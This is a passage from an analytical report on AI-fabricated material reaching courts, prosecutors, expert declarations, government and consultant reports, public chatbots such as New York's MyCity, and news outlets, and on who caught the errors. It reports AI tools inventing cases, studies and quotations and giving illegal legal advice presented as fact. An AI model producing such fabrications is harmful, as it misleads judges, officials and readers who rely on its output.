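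The fake cases may have saved the wife's appeal. She had not supplied a transcript of the hearing, and without one an appeal court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. The two fake cases were enough to rebut that presumption.

A much more serious case reached Georgia's Supreme Court in 2026. Hannah Payne was serving life plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, and had asked for a new trial. An assistant district attorney used AI to draft the state's briefs opposing her request and the order denying it, and didn't verify the citations. The order the judge signed in September 2025 contained at least nine citations to cases that did not exist or did not support the point. Law & Crime reported that the prosecutor's draft of the order was 37 pages long and the signed version 33. The difference suggests that somebody edited the draft without looking up the cases.

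Court TV's *Payne appeal sent back to trial court as justices sanction prosecutor* reported that the justices found the nine bad citations themselves. When they asked the prosecutor about the citations in March 2026, she said someone had revised her draft. The justices replied that the same cases were in her brief. Nine days later she admitted using AI and listed twelve more citations that didn't support her arguments.

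Land (2026) wrote in *Payne v. State* that the filings had "sidetracked" the court from deciding Payne's appeal. The court suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months, threw out the order, and told the trial judge to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had prepared. It did not decide whether Payne should get a new trial.

### Mistakes from judges' own offices

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges issued faulty rulings that their staff had drafted with AI. On 30 June, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit involving the biopharmaceutical company CorMedix. On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued an order pausing a state law that restricted diversity programmes in public schools and universities. Between them, the rulings misquoted state law, mentioned people who did not appear in the case, and attributed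 fake quotes to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, had asked both judges for an explanation. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. His office already banned this, but he had told staff about the ban only verbally. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public court documents.

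Both judges added that an early draft had been put on the public record by mistake, before the usual checks. Their letters, dated a day apart, explained this in almost the same words. If they are right, nobody had reviewed the drafts, so these are not cases of a careful reviewer missing the fakes. But it is quite a coincidence for two offices to make the same mistake within three weeks, and the letters offer no evidence beyond the judges' word.

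Lawyers in the cases caught the errors in both rulings. Defence counsel wrote to Neals 22 days after his opinion appeared. In Mississippi, the defendants filed a motion, and Wingate replaced the order within three days of issuing it. He maintained that the errors did not affect his "core legal reasoning or the ultimate judgment on the merits". Neals later issued a final opinion but did not say in his letter whether the result had changed.

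Both judges also removed the faulty versions from public view, which makes it harder for others to find out what went wrong. Grassley had asked them to restore the originals, MeriTalk reported, and Wingate declined because he didn't want people, especially those without lawyers, to cite a flawed order. That worry is sensible, but a clearly marked copy would have addressed it.

### A Quebec arbitrator

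In arbitration, the two sides agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, and courts can overturn the decision only on narrow grounds. A Quebec care home used arbitration to claim about C$1.2 million from the public health authority. In August 2025 the arbitrator dismissed the claim because the home had missed a 90-day deadline for giving notice.

In a Quebec arbitration involving a care home, the arbitrator supported his reasoning with one legal article and four decisions. Nobody could find the article. Three of the decisions had reference numbers that belonged to unrelated cases, and Quebec's legal information service confirmed that the fourth did not exist. The care home and its trade association asked the Quebec Superior Court to annul the award, and Justice Martin Sheehan did so in April 2026 in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ)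 c. Santé Québec* (2026). According to Practical Law's *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award* (2026), the ruling was the first Canadian decision about a decision-maker's use of AI.

Sheehan could not annul the award just because the arbitrator had got the law wrong. He also rejected the argument that the deadline was illegal, citing a real appeal decision that had upheld a 120-day notice requirement in another contract. He objected because the two sides had chosen a particular person to decide their case, and that person had probably delegated his decision-making to AI and failed to review the result. The arbitrator hadn't admitted this, but Sheehan inferred it because every authority the arbitrator relied on was invented.

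Sheehan found that the failure "probably" had an important effect on the result, because the invented authorities were central to the arbitrator's reasoning and a party could reasonably think that checking them would have led him to reconsider.

I find this last step less convincing than the rest, because an arbitrator who checked properly might have found the real appeal decision and dismissed the claim anyway.

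### An Indian tribunal

In August 2024 a company tribunal in Mumbai relied on six authorities when it allowed a bank to begin insolvency proceedings against a company that had guaranteed a loan. The Supreme Court of India later checked each authority in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026). Three did not exist. Two were real cases, but did not contain the paragraphs the tribunal quoted. The sixth had the wrong case name and a paragraph that did not exist.

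In September 2025 an appellate tribunal upheld the order without noticing the problem, and named the six authorities in its own judgment. A lawyer for one of the company's suspended directors finally raised the problem in the Supreme Court. The bank stated in an affidavit that its lawyers had never cited the cases and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. If so, fining lawyers would not have prevented the error.

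The Supreme Court set aside both rulings on 2 July 2026. It declared that a decision is "no decision" if even "an iota" of invented material enters it, whether or not the material affected the result. The court took no position on who should win. The bank may well win again, since the appellate tribunal had also relied on a clause that kept the guarantee in force after a merger.

The High Court of Andhra Pradesh was more forgiving in an earlier dispute. It upheld a trial court's order that relied on several non-existent cases because it accepted that the junior judge had acted in good faith, according to *Use of AI-Generated Non-Existent Judgments Amounts to Judicial Misconduct* (Nidhi, 2026). The Supreme Court took up that case too, and warned that relying on fake judgments may be misconduct. Sheehan's test falls between the two approaches. He wrote that an award might survive if the use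 of AI was minimal or concerned a less important point.

The strict rule is easy to apply and gives tribunals a strong reason to check their sources. But an innocent party may suffer for the tribunal's mistake, as the bank did when it had to start again nearly two years after winning.

### Prosecutors in England

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, has twice admitted that its staff cited non-existent cases in the High Court.

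In the earlier case, two people were fighting extradition to Romania. A CPS document, which the AI Incident Database dates to 3 June 2025, introduced two invented authorities. According to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*, a junior barrister for the CPS repeated them in another document, and nobody noticed them when the court considered whether to allow the appeal. Junior counsel later questioned them internally, shortly before the other side did.

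By the hearing in February 2026, the CPS had stopped relying on the two authorities, but it did not explain why in its written argument. It later apologised, told the court that the cases had probably come from AI, and blamed a lawyer's failure to check them. Rowe reports in *CPS caught citing ‘non-existent’ cases after lawyer uses AI, judge says* that the CPS reviewed 78 other cases linked to the same lawyer and found no similar problem. The judge accepted the apology and found that the errors had not affected his decision.

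The other case, which became public in November 2026, concerned a boy accused of raping his younger sister when he was 11. When his lawyers challenged the decision to prosecute him, a senior crown prosecutor defended it by citing a 2024 appeal ruling that does not exist. The ruling probably came from an AI summary in an internet search, according to UA.News' *CPS prosecutor cited a non-existent precedent in the High Court*, which relayed a Guardian report. In October the prosecutor admitted the error and said she had meant a real ruling from about 15 years earlier. Two judges called this explanation unsatisfactory but found that the fake case had not changed the outcome. The prosecution went ahead.

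The AI summary is worrying because the prosecutor may never have decided to use a chatbot. Many search engines put an AI answer above the links, so even a lawyer who would never ask ChatGPT for a precedent can copy an invented one. The CPS already required staff to check AI output. After this case, it reminded them to take case law only from reliable legal sources.

### Expert witnesses

Experts have made similar mistakes with academic papers. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a YouTuber and a state legislator challenged a Minnesota law against election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. The state defended the law with a sworn declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The declaration, which Hancock drafted using OpenAI's GPT-4o, cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

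The challengers' lawyers spotted the errors. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration and would not let the state file a corrected one. The state still won at that stage without its expert, because she refused to block the law.

*Concord v. Anthropic* involved a smaller error. Music publishers had sued Anthropic over song lyrics used to train Claude, and a 2025 declaration by an Anthropic data scientist cited a real statistics article with the wrong title and authors. Anthropic's lawyers said they had asked Claude to format the reference and had missed the mistakes when they checked it. The publishers' lawyers caught the mistakes, and the judge struck the passage that relied on the article.

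### Courts' rules for their own staff

Some courts had rules before these incidents. In September 2024 the Canadian Judicial Council told judges that they may not delegate their decisions to a clerk, an assistant or a computer program. The principle is clear, but it doesn't include a way for a busy office to catch an invented citation.

The US federal courts issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025, days after the two faulty rulings came to light. It permits "use of and experimentation with AI tools" while a task force works on permanent rules.

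Neals and Wingate each went further in their own offices. Neals put his ban on generative AI in writing and extended his review process. He exempted ordinary research tools with AI built in, since staff can't avoid them. Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft independently, and attaches a printed copy of each cited case to the final version.

Wingate's printing rule looks more useful to me than the ban. Neals's intern had already broken one ban, and nobody can print a nonexistent case from a legal database. But the rule won't stop anyone from misrepresenting a real case unless somebody reads the printout.

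Georgia's Supreme Court urged trial judges to review proposed orders carefully because a lawyer may have used AI to write them. India's Supreme Court wants a human involved "at every stage" of a decision, and regulations were still under discussion when it ruled in July 2026. These measures are too recent for anyone to know how well they work.

### Does the appeal system catch them?

These cases, like the ones in Charlotin's database, include only fakes that someone noticed. They can't show how often fakes go unnoticed, so it is more informative to look at who caught each one.

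| Decision | Who raised the problem | Did it affect the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia divorce order | The wife, on appeal | Appeal court did not decide |
| New Jersey securities opinion | Defence lawyers | No finding; the judge withdrew it |
| Mississippi restraining order | The defendants | The judge said no |
| Georgia murder case order | The Supreme Court justices | Supreme Court did not decide |
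| Quebec arbitral award | The losing side | Court found that it probably did |
| Indian insolvency order | The losing side, at the second appeal | Supreme Court did not decide |

In five of the seven decisions, the court relied on one of the parties to point out the fakes. In the extradition appeal, a barrister on the CPS's own side questioned them. The justices found the fakes themselves in Payne's case, but a murder appeal in a state's highest court gets far more attention than an ordinary divorce or debt case.

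Review also failed several times before it worked. The Indian order survived a full appeal. The court had the CPS's invented authorities before it when it considered whether to allow the extradition appeal, and nobody noticed they were invented. The Georgia divorce order would probably still stand if the wife had not appealed, and she needed the appeal court's permission to do so.

No higher court is known to have found that a court ruling described here would have been different without an invented authority. The Quebec award comes closest, but it was an arbitrator's decision. Higher courts have made no such finding partly because they didn't need to decide whether the invented authorities changed the result. India's Supreme Court made that question irrelevant, and both Georgia courts sent the cases back without deciding who should have won. The new decisions may provide better evidence.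 For example, if Payne gets a new trial once the judge applies real law to the same facts, the invented cases will look much more important.

Some court rulings have included invented law, as critics feared, but it is impossible to determine how common this is. According to UA.News, Lee, who keeps the British list, pointed out that many lower courts do not publish their decisions. An invented case in an unpublished ruling could go unnoticed indefinitely, particularly if the losing side had no lawyer to check it.

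## Invented sources in government reports and wrong answers from public services

Unlike a lawyer who cites an invented case, a ministry that cites invented studies in a report often has no opponent who gains by exposing them. Officials can act on the report before anyone looks the studies up. Even so, between 2024 and 2026 people outside government found false references or false facts in official material on four continents. AI certainly produced some of these errors and probably produced others.

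### What officials had been told

The most detailed early warning for British officials was the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Foundation models in the public sector* (October 2023). The institute, a London research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, reviewed the literature and held two roundtables with government teams, companies, academics and campaigners. It took the DeepMind team's list of risks and worked out how each might arise in a public service.

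If a chatbot hallucinated, people might apply for benefits they weren't entitled to, or fail to claim ones they were. A badly made tax assistant might recommend dubious deductions. The institute also expected automation bias among users, and pointed out that deferring to a machine makes it harder to tell who is accountable for the decision.

The UK's Cabinet Office had issued short guidance that summer telling civil servants that they had to check the output of such tools, which was prone to bias and misinformation. The MJ, a magazine for local government, carried a similar warning about overreliance and gave as a precedent the Post Office scandal, in which the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers because it trusted faulty accounting software. The scandal is a good example of overtrust, although the software was nothing like a language model.

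These warnings were less specific than the ones about courts. By January 2024, Dahl and colleagues had measured how often models made false statements about American cases, and a judge had already fined two lawyers. Nobody had done comparable work on government documents. The Ada Lovelace Institute's examples of false output involved members of the public getting bad advice, whereas most of the incidents that later made news involved officials and consultants who published invented references. The institute did list policy drafting as a likely use, and it recorded some optimism that the models would catch errors in drafts.

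### Chatbots that answer the public

The warning about bad advice soon came true. In October 2023, the same month as the institute's review, New York City launched a chatbot called MyCity to answer business owners' questions about local rules. The following March, The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, tested it. The chatbot said landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and shopkeepers could refuse cash, all of which are illegal in New York.

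The mayor at the time, Eric Adams, kept the chatbot online with warnings that it might be wrong. In early 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would shut it down to save money. No business is publicly known to have broken the law by following the chatbot's advice. This is weak evidence that none did, because an employer who had taken workers' tips would be unlikely to disclose it.

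*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists Charlie, the Canadian tax agency's chatbot, among the latest additions to the AI Incident Database, for reportedly giving wrong tax guidance "at scale". Canada's auditor general asked Charlie six questions in 2025, and it answered two correctly. But the same audit found that the agency's call-centre staff answered general questions about personal tax correctly only 17% of the time.

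Six questions are far too few to establish an error rate, and Charlie is older than ChatGPT, so its mistakes aren't good evidence about language models. The comparison with the call centre matters more, because a chatbot that is often wrong does additional harm only if people would otherwise have got a better answer, or if they trust it more than they would have trusted the person on the phone.

Atherton also lists a forecast map from the US National Weather Service, published in January 2026, with invented names for towns in Idaho. Residents would have seen the mistake at once, but a business owner who asks MyCity about the law is much less likely to notice a wrong answer, because she is asking about something she doesn't know.

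### Consultants' footnotes

In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review it had commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte for A$440,000. The review examined the computer system that penalises jobseekers on welfare when they miss appointments or other obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

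The Australian Financial Review covered the story in August. According to *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*, a 2026 overview of such cases, Deloitte then admitted in an email to Australia's finance department that "the use of the generative AI tools had resulted in inaccurate outputs". It supplied a corrected version and returned part of its fee.

The overview lists the refund as $290,000 out of $440,000, almost certainly because of a currency mix-up. The full fee was A$440,000, worth about US$290,000 at the time, so the smaller figure appears to be the whole fee in US dollars. Deloitte had agreed to refund only the last instalment.

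A few months later The Independent, a news site in Newfoundland and Labrador, found false citations in another Deloitte report, a 526-page plan for the Canadian province's health workforce. The provincial government had paid about US$1.2 million for it. Deloitte corrected the citations and said that AI had not written the report and that staff had used AI only to support a small number of references.

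The province had already faced the same problem with a report on education. In August 2025 it published a long-term plan for its schools and universities, with two professors as lead authors. Reporters at CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, then found at least 15 references to works that nobody could locate. One cited a 2008 film from the National Film Board, which told CBC it had made no such film. The same reference appears in a University of Victoria style guide, as a made-up example of how to cite a film. The education department acknowledged a small number of possible errors and promised to correct them, but nobody established that AI was responsible.

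Lawyers answer to judges and professional bodies for citing invented cases, but consultants mainly answer to the client under the contract. A client that has already accepted and published a report shares the embarrassment, which gives it a reason to settle for a quick correction.

Canada has since changed its standard terms. The 2026 overview reports that bidders must now disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning", and that the government may assess the risks before or after it awards a contract. Officials can use these disclosures to decide where to look for problems, but someone still has to check the references. A term that let the client withhold payment for each invented source would give the consultant a reason to check them first.

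### American health policy

In May 2025 the White House released the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report, a broad assessment of children's health led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Reporters at the news site NOTUS found that several of the studies it cited did not exist. HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026) says The Washington Post checked the report's 522 footnotes and found that at least 21 had links to dead pages. Some of those pages may have moved, so the number of invented studies was probably smaller.

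The Post also found the string "oaicite" in some of the web addresses. ChatGPT leaves this marker in references copied from it, so somebody very likely used it for at least those references. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called the errors "formatting issues", and a corrected version appeared within hours.

Fifteen months later, citations from Kennedy's department, Health and Human Services (HHS), were before a federal judge. In June 2026 HHS had rewritten the rules for its grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. It cancelled 53 of the 66 active grants and invited new applications for programmes focused on abstinence and "body literacy", a loosely defined approach that emphasises fertility. Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and a sex education group sued.

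An expert witness checked seven articles that HHS had cited in its notices to applicants. Two seem to have been invented, and another three were real papers credited to the wrong journals. *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred HHS on 19 August from applying the new policy while the case continues. In the accompanying opinion, Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

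Several outlets read too much into that phrase. Techdirt's headline, *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026), describes an order Judge Cooper didn't make. Cooper wrote that the citations looked as if HHS had used AI. He did not find that it had, as the Croatian news site 24sata points out in *Nova sramota Kennedyjeva ministarstva*.

### A football match that never took place

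West Midlands Police used AI in a report that helped to exclude supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa on 6 November 2025. Birmingham's safety advisory group, a panel that advises on crowd safety, decided in October that the supporters should not attend. The risk report that police had given the group mentioned trouble at an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, but no such match had taken place.

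The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that this resulted from "some social media scraping", according to The JC's *West Midlands Police accused of using AI in report justifying Maccabi ban*. He repeatedly denied to Parliament that AI was involved. In January 2026 he wrote to the MPs again and admitted that the match had come from Microsoft's Copilot, as Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reported.

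The chief inspector of constabulary was already looking into the matter. His letter to the home secretary of 14 January, HMICFRS's *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), gives only his preliminary views. The most important was that the force had favoured evidence for a conclusion it already preferred, which Police Professional reported under the headline *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*. The home secretary told the House of Commons that police had overstated the threat from the Maccabi fans and understated the threat to them.

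Guildford retired within days. In August the IOPC (2026), which investigates alleged police misconduct, announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It has not yet reported any findings against them.

Confirmation bias can lead an officer to overtrust a chatbot. If he believes that a group of fans is dangerous, he will ask for examples of their bad behaviour, and the chatbot is likely to supply some. He then has little reason to check them, because they fit what he already thought. This isn't quite automation bias, because the officer's own judgment agreed with the chatbot's answer.

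### A withdrawn policy on AI

In April 2026 South Africa's government published a draft national policy on AI and gave the public two months to comment. The draft proposed a national AI commission, an ethics board, a regulator and tax breaks for private investors. News24 reported that at least six of its 67 academic references did not exist. The journals were real, but editors at several of them confirmed that they had never published the articles, according to ABP Live's *South Africa Pulled Its AI Policy*.

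The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April, just over two weeks after publication. The 2026 overview calls this the first time a government has formally withdrawn an official document over AI hallucinations. Malatsi said the "most plausible explanation" was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them, and he promised consequences for those responsible. His wording, which allAfrica's *South Africa* gives in full, is more careful than some of the coverage. TimesLIVE's *Minister Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy* (2026) opens by stating as fact that officials used AI to compile the draft.

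The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, admitted that AI had introduced false sources into two reports on security threats that it published in 2025. Researchers at a German university, the Westfälische Hochschule, had checked the 492 footnotes in one of the reports and found that 26 were wrong.

### How good is the evidence of AI use?

The evidence that AI produced these errors varies a great deal.

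| Evidence | Cases |
|---|---|
| The service was itself a chatbot | MyCity, Charlie |
| The author or publisher admitted using AI | Both Deloitte reports, West Midlands Police, ENISA |
| ChatGPT left markers in the text, but nobody admitted using it | MAHA report |
| Observers inferred it from the false references | South African policy, Newfoundland education plan, HHS grant notices |

People made mistakes with citations long before chatbots existed. A tired assistant can easily credit a real paper to the wrong journal, as someone did with three of the seven HHS articles. An article with an invented title in a real journal is much harder to explain without AI, because a person who made one up would be committing fraud to save a few minutes of searching.

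The Newfoundland film falls between these. A model may well have reproduced the example from the style guide, since developers train models on that sort of text. But a person could also have copied the example as a template and forgotten to replace it.

The distinction hardly matters to readers who want to know whether an official document is reliable, because an invented study supports nothing, whoever invented it. But it does matter for assessing the warnings, because they were about AI. The last row of the table, which contains both of the national policy documents from 2026, should therefore count for less than the others.

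### Did the conclusions survive?

Publishers of these documents often reply that the errors were confined to the references and that the conclusions still stand. This argument can be reasonable, depending on what each false reference was cited to support. If an author cites five studies for a well-known fact and one turns out to be invented, the fact is still true.

The department said the corrections to Deloitte's Australian review left its findings and recommendations unchanged. This is fairly persuasive, because the review mostly examined a computer system, which Deloitte could do without academic literature. The invented quotation from a judgment is more worrying, since a review of a system that penalises people has to get the law right. Rudge argued that nobody could trust recommendations that rested on such foundations. He had a point about trust, but he hadn't shown that any particular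 recommendation was wrong.

Deloitte gave the same assurance about the health workforce plan in Newfoundland, but it is harder to accept there because some of the invented papers supported claims about the cost-effectiveness of recruitment methods. A province with a limited budget could choose one recruitment scheme over another based on such a claim. To defend the conclusion, Deloitte would need real evidence for the same cost estimate, and a corrected footnote provides that only if the new source supports the estimate.

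HHS also said that the substance of the MAHA report was unchanged, but the conclusions stayed the same because nobody had time to test them. Officials replaced the faulty version within hours, which was long enough to find new references but hardly long enough to read the studies and reconsider the claims they were cited to support.

Correcting the references might have been enough to fix the South African draft, because whether a country should have an AI ethics board is largely a political choice that doesn't depend on six nonexistent articles. Malatsi could have done that and continued the consultation, but he withdrew the policy because the fake references had damaged its credibility. The result was a delay rather than a bad decision. ENISA's case is harder to judge, because a wrong footnote in a catalogue of security threats could be anything from a mistyped web address to a citation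 for an attack that never happened.

In the HHS case, the false citations seem to have made little difference to the policy. Cooper objected mainly that Congress had meant the money for a range of evidence-based programmes and that HHS had not justified its change of course. He also noted that the department's own notices "acknowledge a near-absence of evidence" for body literacy, according to The Daily Signal's *Obama Judge Blocks Trump Effort to Redirect Teen Pregnancy Funds*. That admission suggests that officials did not base the policy on the two invented studies.

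HHS cancelled the grants because it objected to what the programmes taught, so it would be wrong to blame a chatbot for the money that organisations lost. HHS would very likely have cancelled the grants even if the footnotes had been accurate. Cooper left the grants, worth about $67 million, cancelled for the time being, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Blocks Trump and RFK Effort to Get More Teens Pregnant*. NPR's *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026) reported that by 25 September HHS had spent only about $500,000 of the $101 million Congress had provided for the year. A non-profit in Montana that taught in 21 counties told NPR it would have to lay off staff.

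Guildford used the same defence in Birmingham. He told MPs that the West Ham match was one element in a document of eight or nine pages and that the force stood by its "key tenets". The ban didn't depend on this match alone, but the inspectorate criticised the rest of the assessment as slanted too, so removing the invented match would not have left a sound report.

Birmingham and the HHS notices suggest that the reply can be true and still not be reassuring. If a conclusion survives the loss of its sources, there may be plenty of other evidence for it, or officials may have settled on it before looking for any. In the second case, AI does a different kind of damage from the one critics described, because it misleads the officials less than it misleads their readers, who see studies cited and assume the officials consulted them.

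The defence doesn't apply to MyCity. A business owner asks one question and gets one answer, and if that answer is wrong, there is no other evidence to rely on.

### Counting without a tracker

Charlotin's database has no known equivalent for government documents. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) is useful journalism, but its five cases are too few to show a trend. Atherton's update covers 108 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between November 2025 and January 2026. Judging by their titles, only about four concern false text or images that a public body or its consultant produced with AI. Deepfake scams are far more common on the list. The database includes those four because somebody reported them, and it has no way of searching government publications for more.

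People outside the bodies concerned found nearly all of these errors. Reporters tested MyCity and checked the footnotes in the MAHA report, the South African draft and both Newfoundland plans. Academics found the errors in Deloitte's Australian review and ENISA's reports. The HHS notices are an exception and most resemble a court case, because the people who stood to lose their grants had a reason to pay an expert to check them. Most government reports don't have a reader with that much at stake and the money to pay for a check.

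Errors in government documents are therefore probably much less likely to be found and made public than errors in court filings, though this also depends on the subject. A report on children's health from a controversial minister will attract reporters, while the references in a regional road maintenance plan may never be checked.

Academic publishing gives some idea of what a systematic search of government reports might find. According to an analysis in the journal *Nature*, cited by ABP Live, over 2.5% of papers published in 2025 contained at least one potentially hallucinated citation, up from 0.3% in 2024. At the 2025 rate, about 50 of every 2,000 government reports with references would contain a suspect citation. The actual rate could be lower, since many official reports cite mostly the government's own statistics, or higher, since they usually don't go through peer review.

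The verdict on invented references in government reports is "cannot be scored". The harm happened, and the known cases are concentrated in 2025 and 2026, as one would expect if it were growing. But a handful of cases a year could easily reflect reporters learning where to look, especially after they saw from the MAHA story how rewarding a footnote check can be. A verdict of "contained" is no better supported than "growing", because nobody has searched thoroughly and found few cases.

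The Ada Lovelace Institute warned mainly of bad advice, while the press mostly found invented sources. This difference, too, may exist because invented sources are easier to detect rather than because the problem changed. Anyone can download a report and check its references years later. A conversation with a government chatbot disappears from view when the user closes the window, and only the agency that runs the chatbot can count how many people received a wrong answer.

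## Fabricated and distorted news

Journalists exposed many of the false references in government documents, but since 2023 news organisations have also published AI fabrications. Critics of language models had expected this. They had also expected people to ask AI systems for the news instead of turning to news organisations, and to believe distorted answers. Checking these two warnings requires different evidence. When a newspaper prints an invented quotation, there is a public record of it, and the person misquoted can complain. Chatbots' answers leave no such record, so researchers have to question the chatbots themselves.

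### CNET's finance articles

In November 2022 the technology site CNET began testing an in-house AI engine on short explainers about personal finance. Editors wrote the outlines, the engine drafted the text, and editors then expanded and corrected it. By January 2023, when the news site Futurism drew attention to these stories, CNET had published 77 of them, about 1% of its output over the period.

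According to one CNET explainer, $10,000 in a savings account paying 3% compound interest would earn $10,300 in the first year. It would actually earn $300, bringing the balance to $10,300. Vice reported that CNET fixed this and other basic mistakes with a 167-word correction.

CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, had written that an editor "with topical expertise" reviewed and fact-checked every story before publication, according to InsideHook's *CNET’s AI-Assisted Articles Are Making Big Mistakes*. When her staff went back over all 77 stories, they corrected 41. Guglielmo said a small number needed substantial correction and several others had minor faults, such as transposed numbers and incomplete company names. CNET paused the project and changed the bylines to make the use of AI clearer.

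Gizmodo said at the time that editors would inevitably fail at checking AI copy. One site's problems can't prove that, but there is good reason to expect the check to be weak, because the editor of an AI draft is the first person to consider whether it is true, while a reporter has normally decided that a sentence is true before an editor sees it.

CNET corrected 41 of the 77 AI-assisted stories it audited, or 53%. Few newsroom scandals have such a figure. But CNET's staff audited only the AI-assisted stories, so the figure doesn't show how many errors the same editors missed in ordinary ones.

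### A summer reading list

On 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times carried a supplement recommending 15 books for the summer. Ten of them didn't exist, though the list attributed them to real authors. Isabel Allende, for example, had never written a novel called *Tidewater Dreams*. The article that broke the story, 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* (2025), reports that Marco Buscaglia, who wrote the list, admitted he had used AI and hadn't checked the result.

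Nobody else had checked it either. The Sun-Times had bought the supplement from King Features, a syndication company owned by Hearst, and its editors did not review it before publication. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran it too. Buscaglia said in NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* (2025) that newspapers "trust that the content they purchase is accurate". So the newspapers trusted King Features, which trusted Buscaglia, who trusted a chatbot. Readers spotted the fakes within two days.

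King Features already prohibited using AI to create content, and it dropped Buscaglia for breaking the ban. The Sun-Times removed the section from its digital edition, extended its editorial standards to licensed material, and didn't charge subscribers for that day's paper, according to Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List*. The harm to readers was slight, since anyone who looked for the Allende novel wasted a few hours at most. Similar errors could do more harm if a publisher bought a supplement on medicines or pensions in the same way.

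### Writers who did not exist

Later in 2025 Jacob Furedi, who edits the newsletter Dispatch, received a pitch from a freelance journalist named Margaux Blanchard. She wanted to write about Gravemont, a disused mining town in Colorado where people supposedly trained in secret to investigate deaths. According to The Mill, Furedi looked the town up and found that it didn't exist.

He alerted Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists. Its investigation, *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles* (Tobitt, 2025), found that Blanchard had already placed stories with several well-known publications, some of which quoted people nobody could trace. Wired had published one about couples who marry inside online games such as Minecraft. Business Insider eventually removed 38 personal essays by Blanchard and other writers whose identity or truthfulness it doubted.

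Wired admitted that the story hadn't gone through a proper fact-check or a final edit by a senior editor, which a newcomer's work should normally get. Blanchard aroused suspicion when she couldn't supply the details that Wired's payment system required and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor then ran the story through two AI detectors, and both rated it as probably written by a human, according to MediaPost's *'Wired' And 'Business Insider' Take Down AI-Generated Articles*.

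This only partly matches the danger critics had described. The editors at Wired thought they were dealing with a person, so they weren't overtrusting a machine. Dishonest writers invented sources long before chatbots, but it took some effort. Now one person can produce pitches, articles and a plausible photograph of the author in minutes.

The same trick still worked in 2026. *AI in journalism*, a running list of such cases (Tobitt, 2026), describes a story about the heartbeat and the brain that *Science* published and then removed three months later. The writer had impersonated a real British freelancer, Caroline Williams, and dealt with the editors only by email. *Science* has found no factual errors in the story so far, though two of its quotations came from other writers' articles.

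Several Canadian outlets ran pieces by "Daniel Robson", who refused to meet editors in person once they had doubts. One editor had accepted Robson partly because other publications already had, which he called "a form of trust cascade". In October, OpenAI disclosed that an operation based in Iran had used ChatGPT to polish articles about the conflict with the United States and had placed almost 100 of them in about a dozen outlets under seven false names.

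An editor at the Mississippi Free Press, like the one at Wired, became suspicious only when a fake author sent an invoice. Editors don't get that warning when propagandists write for free. The Ottawa Citizen didn't pay Robson for his opinion pieces, so he never had to prove his identity to collect a fee.

### Quotations nobody spoke

Overtrust is much plainer in a group of cases from the spring of 2026, in which real journalists published words that their sources had never said. Tobitt's list includes four between March and May:

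| Where it appeared | How the false quotation arose | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica | A reporter pasted a blog post into ChatGPT and later mistook a paraphrase for the original words | The site fired him and tightened its rules |
| Peter Vandermeersch's newsletter | The former newspaper executive worked from AI summaries of reports; 15 of his 53 posts had quotations that another journalist couldn't verify | The publisher Mediahuis suspended him from a fellowship |
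| The New York Times | An AI tool presented its own summary of a politician's views as a quotation | The paper corrected it more than two weeks later |
| Berlingske, a Danish newspaper | A tool that was supposed to summarise experts' quotations from an earlier article never received the article | The paper removed seven paragraphs and suspended the journalist |

In each case, nobody compared the quotation with the original speech, post or report, though the check would have taken a few minutes.

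Vandermeersch said he should have presented the words as paraphrases. That would have been more honest, but a paraphrase can also be wrong. The New York Times had quoted the Canadian opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, as telling "turncoats" in parliament to resign that night and fight a by-election. In the speech that the paper quoted in its correction, he didn't use that word, and he proposed instead that constituents be able to petition to remove a member who switches parties. The first version therefore misstated his policy as well as his language.

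Knowing about hallucination did little to protect these writers. The Ars Technica reporter covered AI. Steven Rosenbaum wrote a book about AI and truth, *The Future of Truth*, published in May 2026 with a foreword by a Nobel laureate. The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* identified more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotations in the sections of the book that its reporters reviewed.

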